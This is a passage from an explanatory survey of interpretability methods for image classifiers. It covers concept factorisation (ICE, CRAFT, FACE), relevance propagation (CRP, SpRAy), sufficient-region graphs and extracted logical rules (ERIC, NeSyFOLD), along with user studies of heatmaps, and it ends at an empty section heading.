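Suppose the first channel responds to a cat's stripes, the second to any fine parallel lines, and the third to grass. The first concept, (2, 1, 0), then represents a striped coat, and its heatmap has 2 and 1 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. The second concept, (0, 1, 3), represents grass, and its heatmap has 0 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row. The second channel would be hard to name with a method that labels channels individually, because it contributes to both concepts,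 but the factorisation divides its activity between them.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which applies this to the last feature maps of a network. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, each concept has a fixed weight for a class, found by multiplying each entry of the concept direction by the matching class weight and adding the products. With class weights of 3, 2 and −2 for "tiger cat", the coat has a weight of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 8$ and the grass has a weight of $1 \times 2 - 3 \times 2 = -4$. The average amounts of the two concepts are 0.75 and 1, so they contribute 6 and −4 to a class score of 2.

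The CAM map for this image has 16 and 4 in the top row and −8 and −4 in the bottom row. Each value is 8 times the coat's heatmap value minus 4 times the grass's. The 4 at the top right is 8 from the coat minus 4 from the grass, but the ordinary heatmap shows only the total.

Real activations do not factor exactly, so the score also includes a contribution from the part of $A$ that $UW^\top$ misses. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this error by feeding the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network and comparing its outputs with the originals. They tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis, a factorisation that allows negative values, preserved the outputs best. Non-negative factorisation came close, although the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. Clustering did worst. Their preference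 for non-negative factorisation therefore depends on people finding its concepts easier to understand.

### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) combines factoring with a measure of importance and a heatmap for each concept. It starts from images that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not, because using only correctly classified images could hide the network's mistakes. It takes random crops of these images, resizes them to the full input size and averages each channel's activations over the crop, so each row of $A$ represents a crop rather than a position. Cropping avoids ACE's artificial filler, and many networks were trained on crops.

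The researchers used 25 concepts per class. To explain a new image, the program keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative amounts $u$ that best reproduce the image's activations. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which suggests that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow. The researchers named these concepts after looking at the crops in which each was strongest.

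Late layers tend to merge the different features of a class, because the final layer only has to separate one class from another. A concept found there may therefore mix several features. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of the unclear concept, collects their activations from an earlier layer and factors those. This can split a concept for "parachute" into several sub-concepts, and the user can repeat the step at still earlier layers.

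**Importance.** To measure effects on the class score, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the score $Y$. It repeats this with many sets of random numbers $M$ and calculates the total Sobol index of each concept $i$:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

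Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except the one for concept $i$. The numerator is how much the score varies, on average, when only concept $i$ changes. The index includes the effects that concept $i$ has in combination with other concepts. Suppose the score is the product of the amounts of stripes and pointed ears, so that neither affects the score without the other. Each concept then has an index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the 1/7 of the variance that comes from the combination.

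Such combinations can appear only if the layers after the factored one are nonlinear. If a single linear layer follows, the score is just the sum of the concepts' contributions. In the tiger cat example, the coat contributes 6 and the grass −4, so the indices are 36/52 and 16/52, or 69% and 31%. The indices do not show that the grass lowered the class score, because variance is never negative.

The researchers compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores on 100,000 ImageNet images. When they removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking, and when they added concepts, it rose faster. The same was true for concepts from three other kinds of factorisation. This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence that the concepts themselves are the right ones, since both rankings used the same concepts.

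**Concept heatmaps.** CRAFT can locate a concept by running Grad-CAM with the amount of the concept, $u_i$, in place of the class score. This requires the gradient of $u_i$, which has no simple formula because $u$ is the solution to a fitting problem. CRAFT computes the gradient by implicitly differentiating the conditions that the best fit must satisfy. The resulting map shows where the network detected the concept, but a user also needs the Sobol index to judge whether the concept mattered.

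CRAFT passed the random-weights test because its concepts changed drastically, and mostly reflected colour, when the model's weights were randomised. But the factorisation is not always unique. In the 2×2 example it is unique apart from scaling, because some positions contain only the coat and others only the grass. If every position mixed the two, other pairs of concepts would reproduce the activations equally well. The researchers found little variation between runs in their importance tests but had no guarantee of a unique factorisation.

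### Relevance passed back through chosen channels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) keeps the network's channels as they are and separates their contributions to one prediction. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older heatmap method. LRP starts with the class score and passes it backwards as "relevance". Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

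$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the shares that reach the pixels form a heatmap.

CRP adds a filter to this process. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the ones the user selects, then continues backwards. This produces a separate heatmap for each channel, whose values add up to the channel's contribution to the prediction. For a photograph of a northern flicker (a spotted woodpecker), the channel for dotted texture contributed most, while other channels marked a red spot and the black eyes. The ordinary heatmap had mainly shown that the head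 mattered.

The same calculation gives a hierarchy. CRP measures how much relevance flows from a channel to each channel in the layer below and draws the largest flows as a graph. In a VGG-16 network, a channel that seemed to respond to an animal on a branch drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. CRP traces the connections the network used for a particular image, whereas CRAFT finds sub-concepts through separate factorisations.

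People again name the channels by looking at example images. Achtibat and colleagues choose images in which the channel had the most relevance to a prediction, because the network may not use the channel in the images that activate it most. They show the difference between activation and relevance with a group of channels that respond to buttons. On a photograph of a laptop, channels for round buttons and for keyboard keys were both active, but the round-button channels had negative relevance for "laptop" and the keyboard channel had positive relevance. For "remote control", the signs were nearly reversed.

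Achtibat and colleagues also used CRP to find a shortcut in VGG-16, where several channels responded to a faint watermark on a picture of a safe. They switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that it had helped the network recognise the safe but was not essential. One of these channels was also highly relevant to other classes. It responded to similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, but also to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. Deleting the channel would therefore remove useful evidence along with the shortcut.

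A channel's contribution is easier to trace than a factored concept's, but a concept is often spread over several channels. When it is, CRP precisely traces the contributions of channels that have no clear meaning on their own, and the user has to group them.

### Clusters of heatmaps

Someone has to look at a suspicious heatmap before CRP can show which channels are responsible for it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which searches a whole dataset for such heatmaps. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

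SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering links each heatmap to its closest neighbours and looks for groups with few links between them. The eigenvalues from this calculation show how clearly the groups separate. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

The researchers used SpRAy to analyze how an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, recognized horses in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The heatmaps fell into four groups. One marked horses and riders, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this text. Removing it greatly weakened the classifier's response, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification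 from "car" to "horse". Removing the text hardly changed the response of a neural network trained on the same pictures.

That network had a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that a program had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand. Changing how the program filled the edges strongly affected the network's output.

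SpRAy compares only the location of the evidence, so the source text produced two groups, one for upright and one for wide photographs, because it appeared in a different place in each. A shortcut that appears in varying places would be harder to find, and two features in the same place could end up in one group. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes larger collections easier to inspect by plotting the heatmaps as points, with similar ones close together. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), SpRAy separated handwritten zeros that a network recognised by their red colour from those it recognised by shape. This was a useful but easy check, because the researchers had coloured half of the zeros red themselves and knew what to expect.

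### Using the model's outputs during factoring

Ordinary factoring minimises the error in reproducing the activations, regardless of how the network uses them. It penalises an error of 1 equally in a channel with a class weight of 0, where the error does not change the score, and in a channel with a weight of 10, where it changes the score by 10.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 labelled correctly, replaced their activations with reconstructions and ran the last layer again. With CRAFT's reconstructions, the network still labelled only 40% of the trains correctly. In other cases the top label stayed the same but the probabilities shifted considerably.

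Their own method, FACE, adds a second term to the quantity that the program minimises:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A - UW^\top\|^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A) \,\|\, p(UW^\top)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities from the reconstruction differ from the original ones. The table shows results for ten ImageNet classes and ResNet-34. In this version of the deletion test, a higher score means that accuracy fell faster as the top concepts were removed.

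| Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence of probabilities | Concept insertion | Concept deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

FACE reproduces the activations less accurately than ICE but preserves the predictions better. Its gain in the deletion test is more informative than its lower divergence, which FACE minimises directly. Bhusal and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits the change in the probabilities, but for a divergence of 0.220 the limit is loose, allowing the absolute differences to add up to 0.66 out of a possible 2. Increasing $\lambda$ too far worsened the insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet.

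The methods can also disagree about the same network. For the label "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. FACE's better scores somewhat support this, but they are averages over many images and four labels. Covering the hair and then the face in the same photographs would test the claim more directly.

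### Measuring how unfaithful the concepts are

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for concepts. Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind, disturb other concepts, or produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network's response to such activations means little. They also object to ICE's test, which feeds the reconstructed activations back into the network, because the network then does the difficult part of the calculation and the test doesn't use the importance scores that the user sees.

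Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), asks whether the explanation is enough to calculate the class scores by simple addition:

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_k \beta_{c,k} \, u_{c,k}$$

Here $u_{c,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $c$ and $\beta_{c,k}$ is its stated importance. SURF compares the results with the network's scores for all classes, and also turns both into probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, so it runs from 0 to 1.

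To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja used the network's own final weights as a perfect explanation, then randomised the importances, and then the concept directions as well. SURF's probability error rose from 0 with the perfect explanation to 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with both randomised. ICE's test still gave a perfect result when only the importances were random. A third test, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, matched the original labels for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the fully random one.

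They then compared seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the categories of the Caltech-101 collection, with five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top label as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | Non-negative factoring of crops | 0.878 | 90.6% |
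| ICE | Non-negative factoring of positions | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | MCD with segmented objects | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained network with few active concepts | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT usually picks the right label, but its probability error is about the same as a random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to learning a class's concepts only from images of that class. Such concepts describe images of other classes poorly, and SURF counts the errors for every class. Using more concepts barely helped CRAFT and ICE, and sometimes made them worse.

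The test is too strict for some of these methods. Sobol indices measure shares of variance and weren't designed to be multiplied by concept amounts and added up. In the tiger cat example, doing this with the indices of 0.69 and 0.31 and the average amounts gives a score of about 0.83, while the correct weights, 8 and −4, give the true score of 2. CRAFT's result therefore shows that a reader cannot get the network's answer by adding up the importances in CRAFT's list, which is how many people would read a bar chart of concepts. It does not show that the concepts are irrelevant to the network. Kumar and Ahuja did not test FACE, and SURF cannot evaluate CRAFT's sub-concepts from earlier layers because it works only for the final layer.

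### Factors without names

Factoring produces numbered columns, and someone still has to decide what each one means. The CRAFT paper acknowledges that some concepts are hard to label, and that a user who expects to find a certain feature may see it in the examples. The numbering is also specific to each factorisation, so the third concept for "guitar" has no connection with the third concept for "violin".

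*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* adds that a factor may change meaning even within a class. FACE's leading factor marked a different region in each of several photographs of electric guitars, so a name based on one picture would be wrong for the next. The researchers avoid this by using CLIP to help fix a named map for each concept before factoring.

A factor may highlight different parts of an object in different images and still respond to the same feature. For example, a factor that highlights the body of one guitar and the fretboard of another might be responding to the strings, which run over both. The heatmaps alone cannot show whether it is, but editing the photographs could. If removing the strings lowered the factor's value in both photographs and repainting the wood did not, "strings" would be a reasonable name for the factor.

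## Graphs, trees and logical rules, 2020 to 2026

A list of concepts, even well-named ones, does not show how the network combines them. Either of two features might be enough, or the network might need both. It might also use the absence of a feature as evidence, choosing "bedroom" partly because it detects no sink. A heatmap cannot show any of this, because it has only one number per position and an absent feature has no position.

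*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by a team at Oregon State University, describes how the researchers found interchangeable evidence. The network was confident about a photograph of a school bus when it was given only part of the image, and also when it was given everything except that part. The part would therefore rate as decisive on an insertion test but unimportant on a deletion test.

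Concept methods can hide such alternatives too. The same team had trained a small extra network to compress a classifier's activations into a few features that were enough to reproduce its output. If some images of a class show feature A and the rest show feature B, a single compressed feature meaning "A or B" can meet this requirement. For downy woodpeckers, one compressed feature marked the red spot on the heads of males and a different area on females.

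### Minimal sufficient sets of regions

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for every small part of an image that is enough by itself. They divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, hide some of them and run the network on the rest. Write $f_c(N)$ for the probability of class $c$ when only the patches in the set $N$ are visible, and $f_c(x)$ for the probability on the whole image. The set is a minimal sufficient explanation if

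$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9 \, f_c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_c(N') < 0.9 \, f_c(x) \ \text{ for every smaller set } N' \text{ inside } N$$

Suppose a network recognises a bird with these confidences:

| Visible parts | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.95 |
| Head and wing | 0.90 |
| Head and tail | 0.88 |
| Wing and tail | 0.35 |
| Head | 0.50 |
| Wing | 0.20 |
| Tail | 0.15 |

A sufficient set must reach 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The head and wing do so together but not separately, and so do the head and tail. In logical notation, the network recognises the bird if

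$$(\text{head} \land \text{wing}) \lor (\text{head} \land \text{tail}) = \text{head} \land (\text{wing} \lor \text{tail})$$

The head is necessary, and the wing and tail can replace each other. Hiding one part at a time would make the wing look unimportant, because the confidence falls only from 0.95 to 0.88 when the head and tail are still visible.

A heatmap might give a bird's head a value of 2 and its wing and tail 1 each. These values fit a network that recognizes the bird from its head plus either its wing or its tail (a total of at least 3). They also fit a network that needs all three parts (a total of 4), or one that needs either the head alone or the wing and tail together (a total of at least 2).

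For some combinations, no values work. Suppose the head and wing are enough, and so are the tail and feet, but the head and tail are not, and neither are the wing and feet. The values of the two sufficient pairs must then total at least twice the threshold, and those of the two insufficient pairs must total less than twice the threshold. This is impossible because both totals contain the same four numbers.

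### Searching for the sets and drawing the graph

A grid of 49 patches has more than 500 trillion sets of patches, so Shitole and colleagues use a beam search, which builds a fixed number of promising sets at the same time. It starts with the highest-ranked patches in a heatmap. At each step, it tries adding to each set each of the 15 highest-ranked patches not already in it, runs the network on every result and keeps the best sets. The search stops when the sets it keeps are sufficient.

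In the bird example, a search that keeps two sets might start with the head in one and the wing in the other. Adding one part to each gives head and wing, head and tail, or wing and tail. The search keeps the best two, and both are sufficient. A search that kept only one set would have found the head and wing but missed the other sufficient set.

Many of the sets found in a real search are nearly the same, so the program selects three that overlap as little as possible. These become the top nodes of a structured attention graph. Below each node, the program draws every set that results from removing one patch and labels it with the network's confidence. It repeats this for sets whose confidence is still at least 40%.

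For the bird, "head and wing" scores 0.90 and leads to "head" at 0.50 and "wing" at 0.20. "Head and tail" scores 0.88 and leads to the same "head" node and to "tail" at 0.15. The graph shows that both sufficient sets include the head, and that removing it lowers the score more than removing the wing or the tail.

One of the real graphs shows why a network labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". The photograph contained a fence that looked like a cart. The network's confidence in "shopping cart" was above 83% when the fence and its reflection were both visible, but 52% with the fence alone. The reflection was not enough by itself, so it mainly added to the effect of the fence.

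### How often one region is not the whole story

About 80% of ImageNet's validation images had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image. Ten patches chosen with Grad-CAM were sufficient for only about 50%. The search for these sets has an advantage because it tests combinations of patches on the network until one is sufficient.

With the widest search at this resolution, 79% of images had only one sufficient set, and 18% had two to four sets with no patch in common. When the researchers let two sets share one patch, 59% had one set and 31% had two to five. They also report an average of about two non-overlapping sets per image, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages. A narrower search found fewer alternative sets, so even the widest one may have missed some.

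The heatmap that guides the search comes from I-GOS, a method from the same Oregon State team that perturbs the image, looking for a small mask that lowers the class score as much as possible. It does not use Grad-CAM's channel weights, so errors from averaging gradients do not enter the graph. The heatmap only determines which sets the search tries, so a poor one can cause the search to miss a sufficient set. It cannot make an insufficient set look sufficient, because every confidence in the graph is an output of the original network.

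However, the method is slower, as finding an explanation took an average of 3.1 seconds with Grad-CAM and 27.8 seconds with the widest search, and drawing the graph took about 10 seconds more. The graph is also no longer linked to channels, so, like a heatmap, it does not show what the network used in each patch. People still predicted the network's responses better with these graphs than with heatmaps.

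The confidences also depend on how the program hides the other patches. Shitole and colleagues made them black in the main experiments. When they blurred the patches instead, small sets were enough for more images, probably because black patches create artificial edges. The Oregon State retrospective also recommends blurring, heavily enough that the network's confidence is close to zero when the whole image is blurred.

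Finding the regions that are sufficient for a prediction can still expose serious faults in a network. The team found that a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays sometimes did so when the chest was blurred and only a printed character in the corner was visible. Grad-CAM's coarse map had highlighted the chest. Removing such characters from the data significantly improved networks' performance on new images.

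A structured attention graph can show that a classification depends on either or both of two parts of an image, but not that it depends on a part being absent. Shitole and colleagues assume that showing more of an image never lowers the network's confidence. This assumption is false if a visible sink lowers the network's confidence in "bedroom", and the graph cannot represent the sink's absence as a reason for that label.

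### Trees of segments

*Explaining with trees*, by Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, uses a hierarchical segmentation instead of square patches, which cut across the parts of an object. The segmentation is a tree of regions in which small segments join to form larger ones. For example, an eye and a beak might join to form a head, which might join the body to form a bird. Their framework, xAiTrees, can use segments that suit human viewers or segments derived from the model. It combines the tree with existing explanation methods to produce explanations at several scales.

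Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues report that the results are more faithful and easier to interpret than traditional methods' results, and that they help to identify biases. Like an attention graph, the tree is meant to explain the original network rather than a substitute model. It records how regions are nested, so it can help a reader judge whether the evidence is in the beak or in the whole head. Nesting alone does not show that either of two branches would be enough for the prediction.

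### From activations to a rule

A logical rule can include the absence of a feature as a condition. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracts such rules from the feature maps of a convolutional network, usually those of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM uses the same maps, but ERIC computes no gradients or channel weights. It reduces each feature map to its norm, a single number that measures the overall strength of the response. A channel counts as true for an image if its norm is above its average on the training images, and false otherwise. Decision trees then learn which combinations of true and false channels predict the network's answer, and each path through a tree becomes a rule.

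Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, use a different threshold for each channel $k$:

$$\theta_k = 0.6 \, \bar{a}_k + 0.7 \, \sigma_k$$

$\bar{a}_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's norm over the training images. The rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, produces general rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird and not a penguin".

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review, illustrate the result with a rule that labels an image "bedroom" if the model detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. Such a rule could arise from three channels with these invented values:

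| Channel | Average norm | Standard deviation | Threshold | Norm for this image | Value | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 5 | true | bed |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | true | pillow |
| 77 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | false | sink |

The rule learner receives only the true and false values for thousands of images and each image's class. It might find the rule `target(X,'bedroom') :- 12(X), 40(X), not 77(X)`, where `:-` means "if". A separate step replaces the channel numbers with names. For a new image, an interpreter can then print the justification that the image is a bedroom because "bed" and "pillow" are true and there is no evidence of "sink".

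In a 2023 workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues translate one rule as saying that an image is a kitchen if it has cabinets, no bed, and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. The rule itself refers to six cabinet channels, and an active bed channel rules out "kitchen" only if one particular cabinet channel is inactive. The English sentence is therefore simpler and stricter than the rule.

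The order of the rules also matters, because the program uses the first one that applies. A 2023 preprint by Padalkar and colleagues includes a program that distinguishes bathrooms from bedrooms. One seemingly absurd rule chooses "bedroom" if a certain bed channel is inactive, but it never applies because the rule above it has the same condition and chooses "bathroom".

### Accuracy, agreement and size

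Townsend and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks to distinguish three types of road scene at a time, and extracted a program from each network. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the program had 25 rules and used only 33 of the layer's 512 channels. Its test accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 94.7% for the network. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the program's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 90.9% for the network. Extracting rules from several layers lowered accuracy further and made the programs grow exponentially.

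Padalkar and colleagues compared the two systems on indoor scenes and German traffic signs. Agreement is the share of images on which the program and the network give the same answer. The number of conditions includes every channel and exception in the rules, counting repeats.

| Task | Network accuracy | ERIC accuracy | ERIC conditions | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD agreement | NeSyFOLD conditions |
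|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 89% | 52 | 92% | 93% | 28 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 81% | 118 | 84% | 85% | 49 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 63% | 171 | 64% | 67% | 131 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 36% | 208 | 42% | 46% | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 626 | 75% | 75% | 418 |

ERIC's agreement was 2 to 7 percentage points lower than NeSyFOLD's. The researchers took ERIC's results from earlier papers because its code is proprietary, so small differences may come from the networks rather than the rule learners. NeSyFOLD's programs are smaller mainly because their rules are shorter. For five rooms, the workshop paper lists more rules for NeSyFOLD (52) than for ERIC (36).

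Both systems become much less useful as the number of classes grows. With ten classes of room, the output of NeSyFOLD's program differs from the network's on more than half of the images, so the program can hardly explain the network's decisions.

Retraining the network to use only a few channels per class shortened the rules considerably. For three rooms, the number of conditions fell from 49 to 16 and accuracy rose slightly to 86%. For traffic signs, the conditions fell from 418 to 99 and accuracy rose to 85%. But these rules describe the retrained network, so this method, like CAM, can't explain an existing network without changing it.

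### What thresholding loses

Converting a feature map's norm to true or false discards the strength of the response. With a threshold of 3.8, norms of 3.9 and 39 both become true, while 3.7 becomes false, although the network might treat 3.7 and 3.9 almost identically. Padalkar and colleagues say this loss of information is why accuracy falls as the number of classes grows, since larger tasks involve more channels.

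The norm also discards where in the image a channel responds, although the fully connected layers of VGG-16 can treat the top and bottom differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prevented a VGG-16 from using the bottom of the image, but a dog there would still activate the dog channels. A program extracted from that network could therefore output "dog" because of an animal that had no effect on the network's own output.

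### Names that do not fit the rules

The accuracy of the rules doesn't depend on the names given to the channels, so an accurate program can have misleading names. Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's channels by hand after looking at the ten images that activated each one most strongly. One rule became "street if there is a crowd and no grass". They point out that this rule makes sense only because the network's only options were streets, forest roads and desert roads. Some channels were hard to name, including one they called "TreesMisc".

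NeSyFOLD names each channel automatically by comparing its feature maps with objects that people outlined, much as Network Dissection does. It takes the ten images whose feature maps have the highest norms and measures how much of the highlighted area each object fills. If several objects score almost equally, it joins their names, as in "sink1_wall1_toilet1".

Padalkar and colleagues call this score intersection over union, but they divide the overlap by the highlighted area alone, which favours large objects. Suppose a channel highlights 100 pixels, where 60 lie on a building that covers 600 pixels and the other 40 exactly cover a window. NeSyFOLD's score is 0.6 for "building" and 0.4 for "window". True intersection over union would be 60/640, or about 0.09, for "building" and 40/100, or 0.4, for "window", which would change the channel's name from "building" to "window".

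The 2023 preprint includes a program that classifies images of desert roads, forest roads and streets, in which 15 of the 18 named channels are called "building". One rule labels an image "forest road" if the channel "building9" is active and two exceptions do not apply. NeSyFOLD's programs for this task were 92% accurate on average, so the channels evidently carry useful information, but a reader would learn little from their names. The scoring formula may partly explain these uninformative names. After the network was retrained to use fewer channels, the rules made more sense, using "trees" to identify forest roads and "sky" to identify desert roads.

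A small experiment in the workshop paper supports some of the names. The researchers trained a network on images of deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote a rule by hand that labels an image "beach" if it contains sand and water. The rule correctly labelled 690 of 1,000 beach photographs, although the network had not been trained on beaches. They tested it only on beach photographs, so the result does not show how often it would label a desert or a lake as a beach.

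### Explaining the network or replacing it

ERIC and NeSyFOLD replace the layers after the chosen feature maps with a program of logical rules. Sawant and Krejčí object that such rules often explain an approximation of the network's decisions rather than the computation the network performs. For example, a network might add up weak evidence from hundreds of channels, while a rule with three conditions gives the same answer on most images.

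Townsend and colleagues claim that their rules faithfully represent how the network reaches its answers. They show three photographs for which the network and the rules gave the same wrong label, including a forest road with few trees labelled as a desert road. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, but three selected examples are not enough to support such a general claim.

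High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two accurate classifiers agree on most images. For three rooms, the network was right 94% of the time and NeSyFOLD's program 84%. If their mistakes were unrelated and evenly spread over the wrong classes, they would agree on about 79% of the images. They actually agreed on 85%. For ten rooms, the same calculation gives 31%, and the measured figure was 46%. The programs reproduce some of the network's particular behaviour, but much of the agreement comes from both being right.

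A better test would change something inside the network, for example by switching off a pillow channel that a rule depends on. The network's answer should then change whenever the program's does. Neither team reports such a test.

Padalkar and colleagues also propose letting the program itself produce the answer, in which case the objection does not apply. The rule that applied is then the actual reason for the answer, at least from the channels onwards. For three rooms, this lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the convolutional layers that determine whether "bed" is true remain as hard to understand as before.

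## Tests with people, 2020 to 2026

An explanation can match what a network computed and still be useless to its reader. Deletion tests and agreement rates cannot detect this, because they don't involve a reader. In the 2016 studies of Guided Grad-CAM, crowd workers were asked to name a class or choose the better of two networks. Later researchers gave people tasks closer to practical use: spotting a network's wrong answers, predicting its next answer or finding a fault in it.

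### Spotting wrong answers

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay people to accept or reject the labels a ResNet-34 gave to photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the network's confidence and three random training pictures of the predicted class. One group saw only these, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. One of these groups saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Another group saw maps from a salient-object detector, which marks whatever stands out in a picture, independently of the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph.

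The table shows how often people made the right decision.

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did no better with Grad-CAM than with no explanation or with a map made without using the classifier. Only nearest-neighbour pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, no explanation helped, and two made people significantly less accurate. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the pictures in the study, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

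Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest to match the normal mix in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps beat it by about 6 to 8 percentage points. But people with only the confidence score beat the rule by 4 points, and people with the object detector's maps also beat it by about 6 to 8, so the improvement is hard to credit to anything the heatmaps showed about the classifier. On dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule.

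Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* whether explanations make wrong predictions look right. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, and hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When shown Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs of birds, they judged 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones to be correct. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

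Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The study had no group without explanations, since a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would give people nothing to judge. The heatmaps failed to expose errors, but without that comparison the study could not measure how much of the misplaced belief they caused.

In the second task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own heatmap, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly, but 26.4% of the time when it had not, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Kim and colleagues instead asked which answer the network had given, people were right 53.6% of the time even on the misidentified birds. People could tell something from the heatmaps about which answer the network had given, but almost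 nothing about whether that answer was correct.

Both teams also checked whether the usual localization scores predict how useful a heatmap is to people. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 between these scores and people's accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and nearly none in their other comparisons. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship. So a method can outline objects better without helping people judge the network's answers.

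### Predicting the network's next answer

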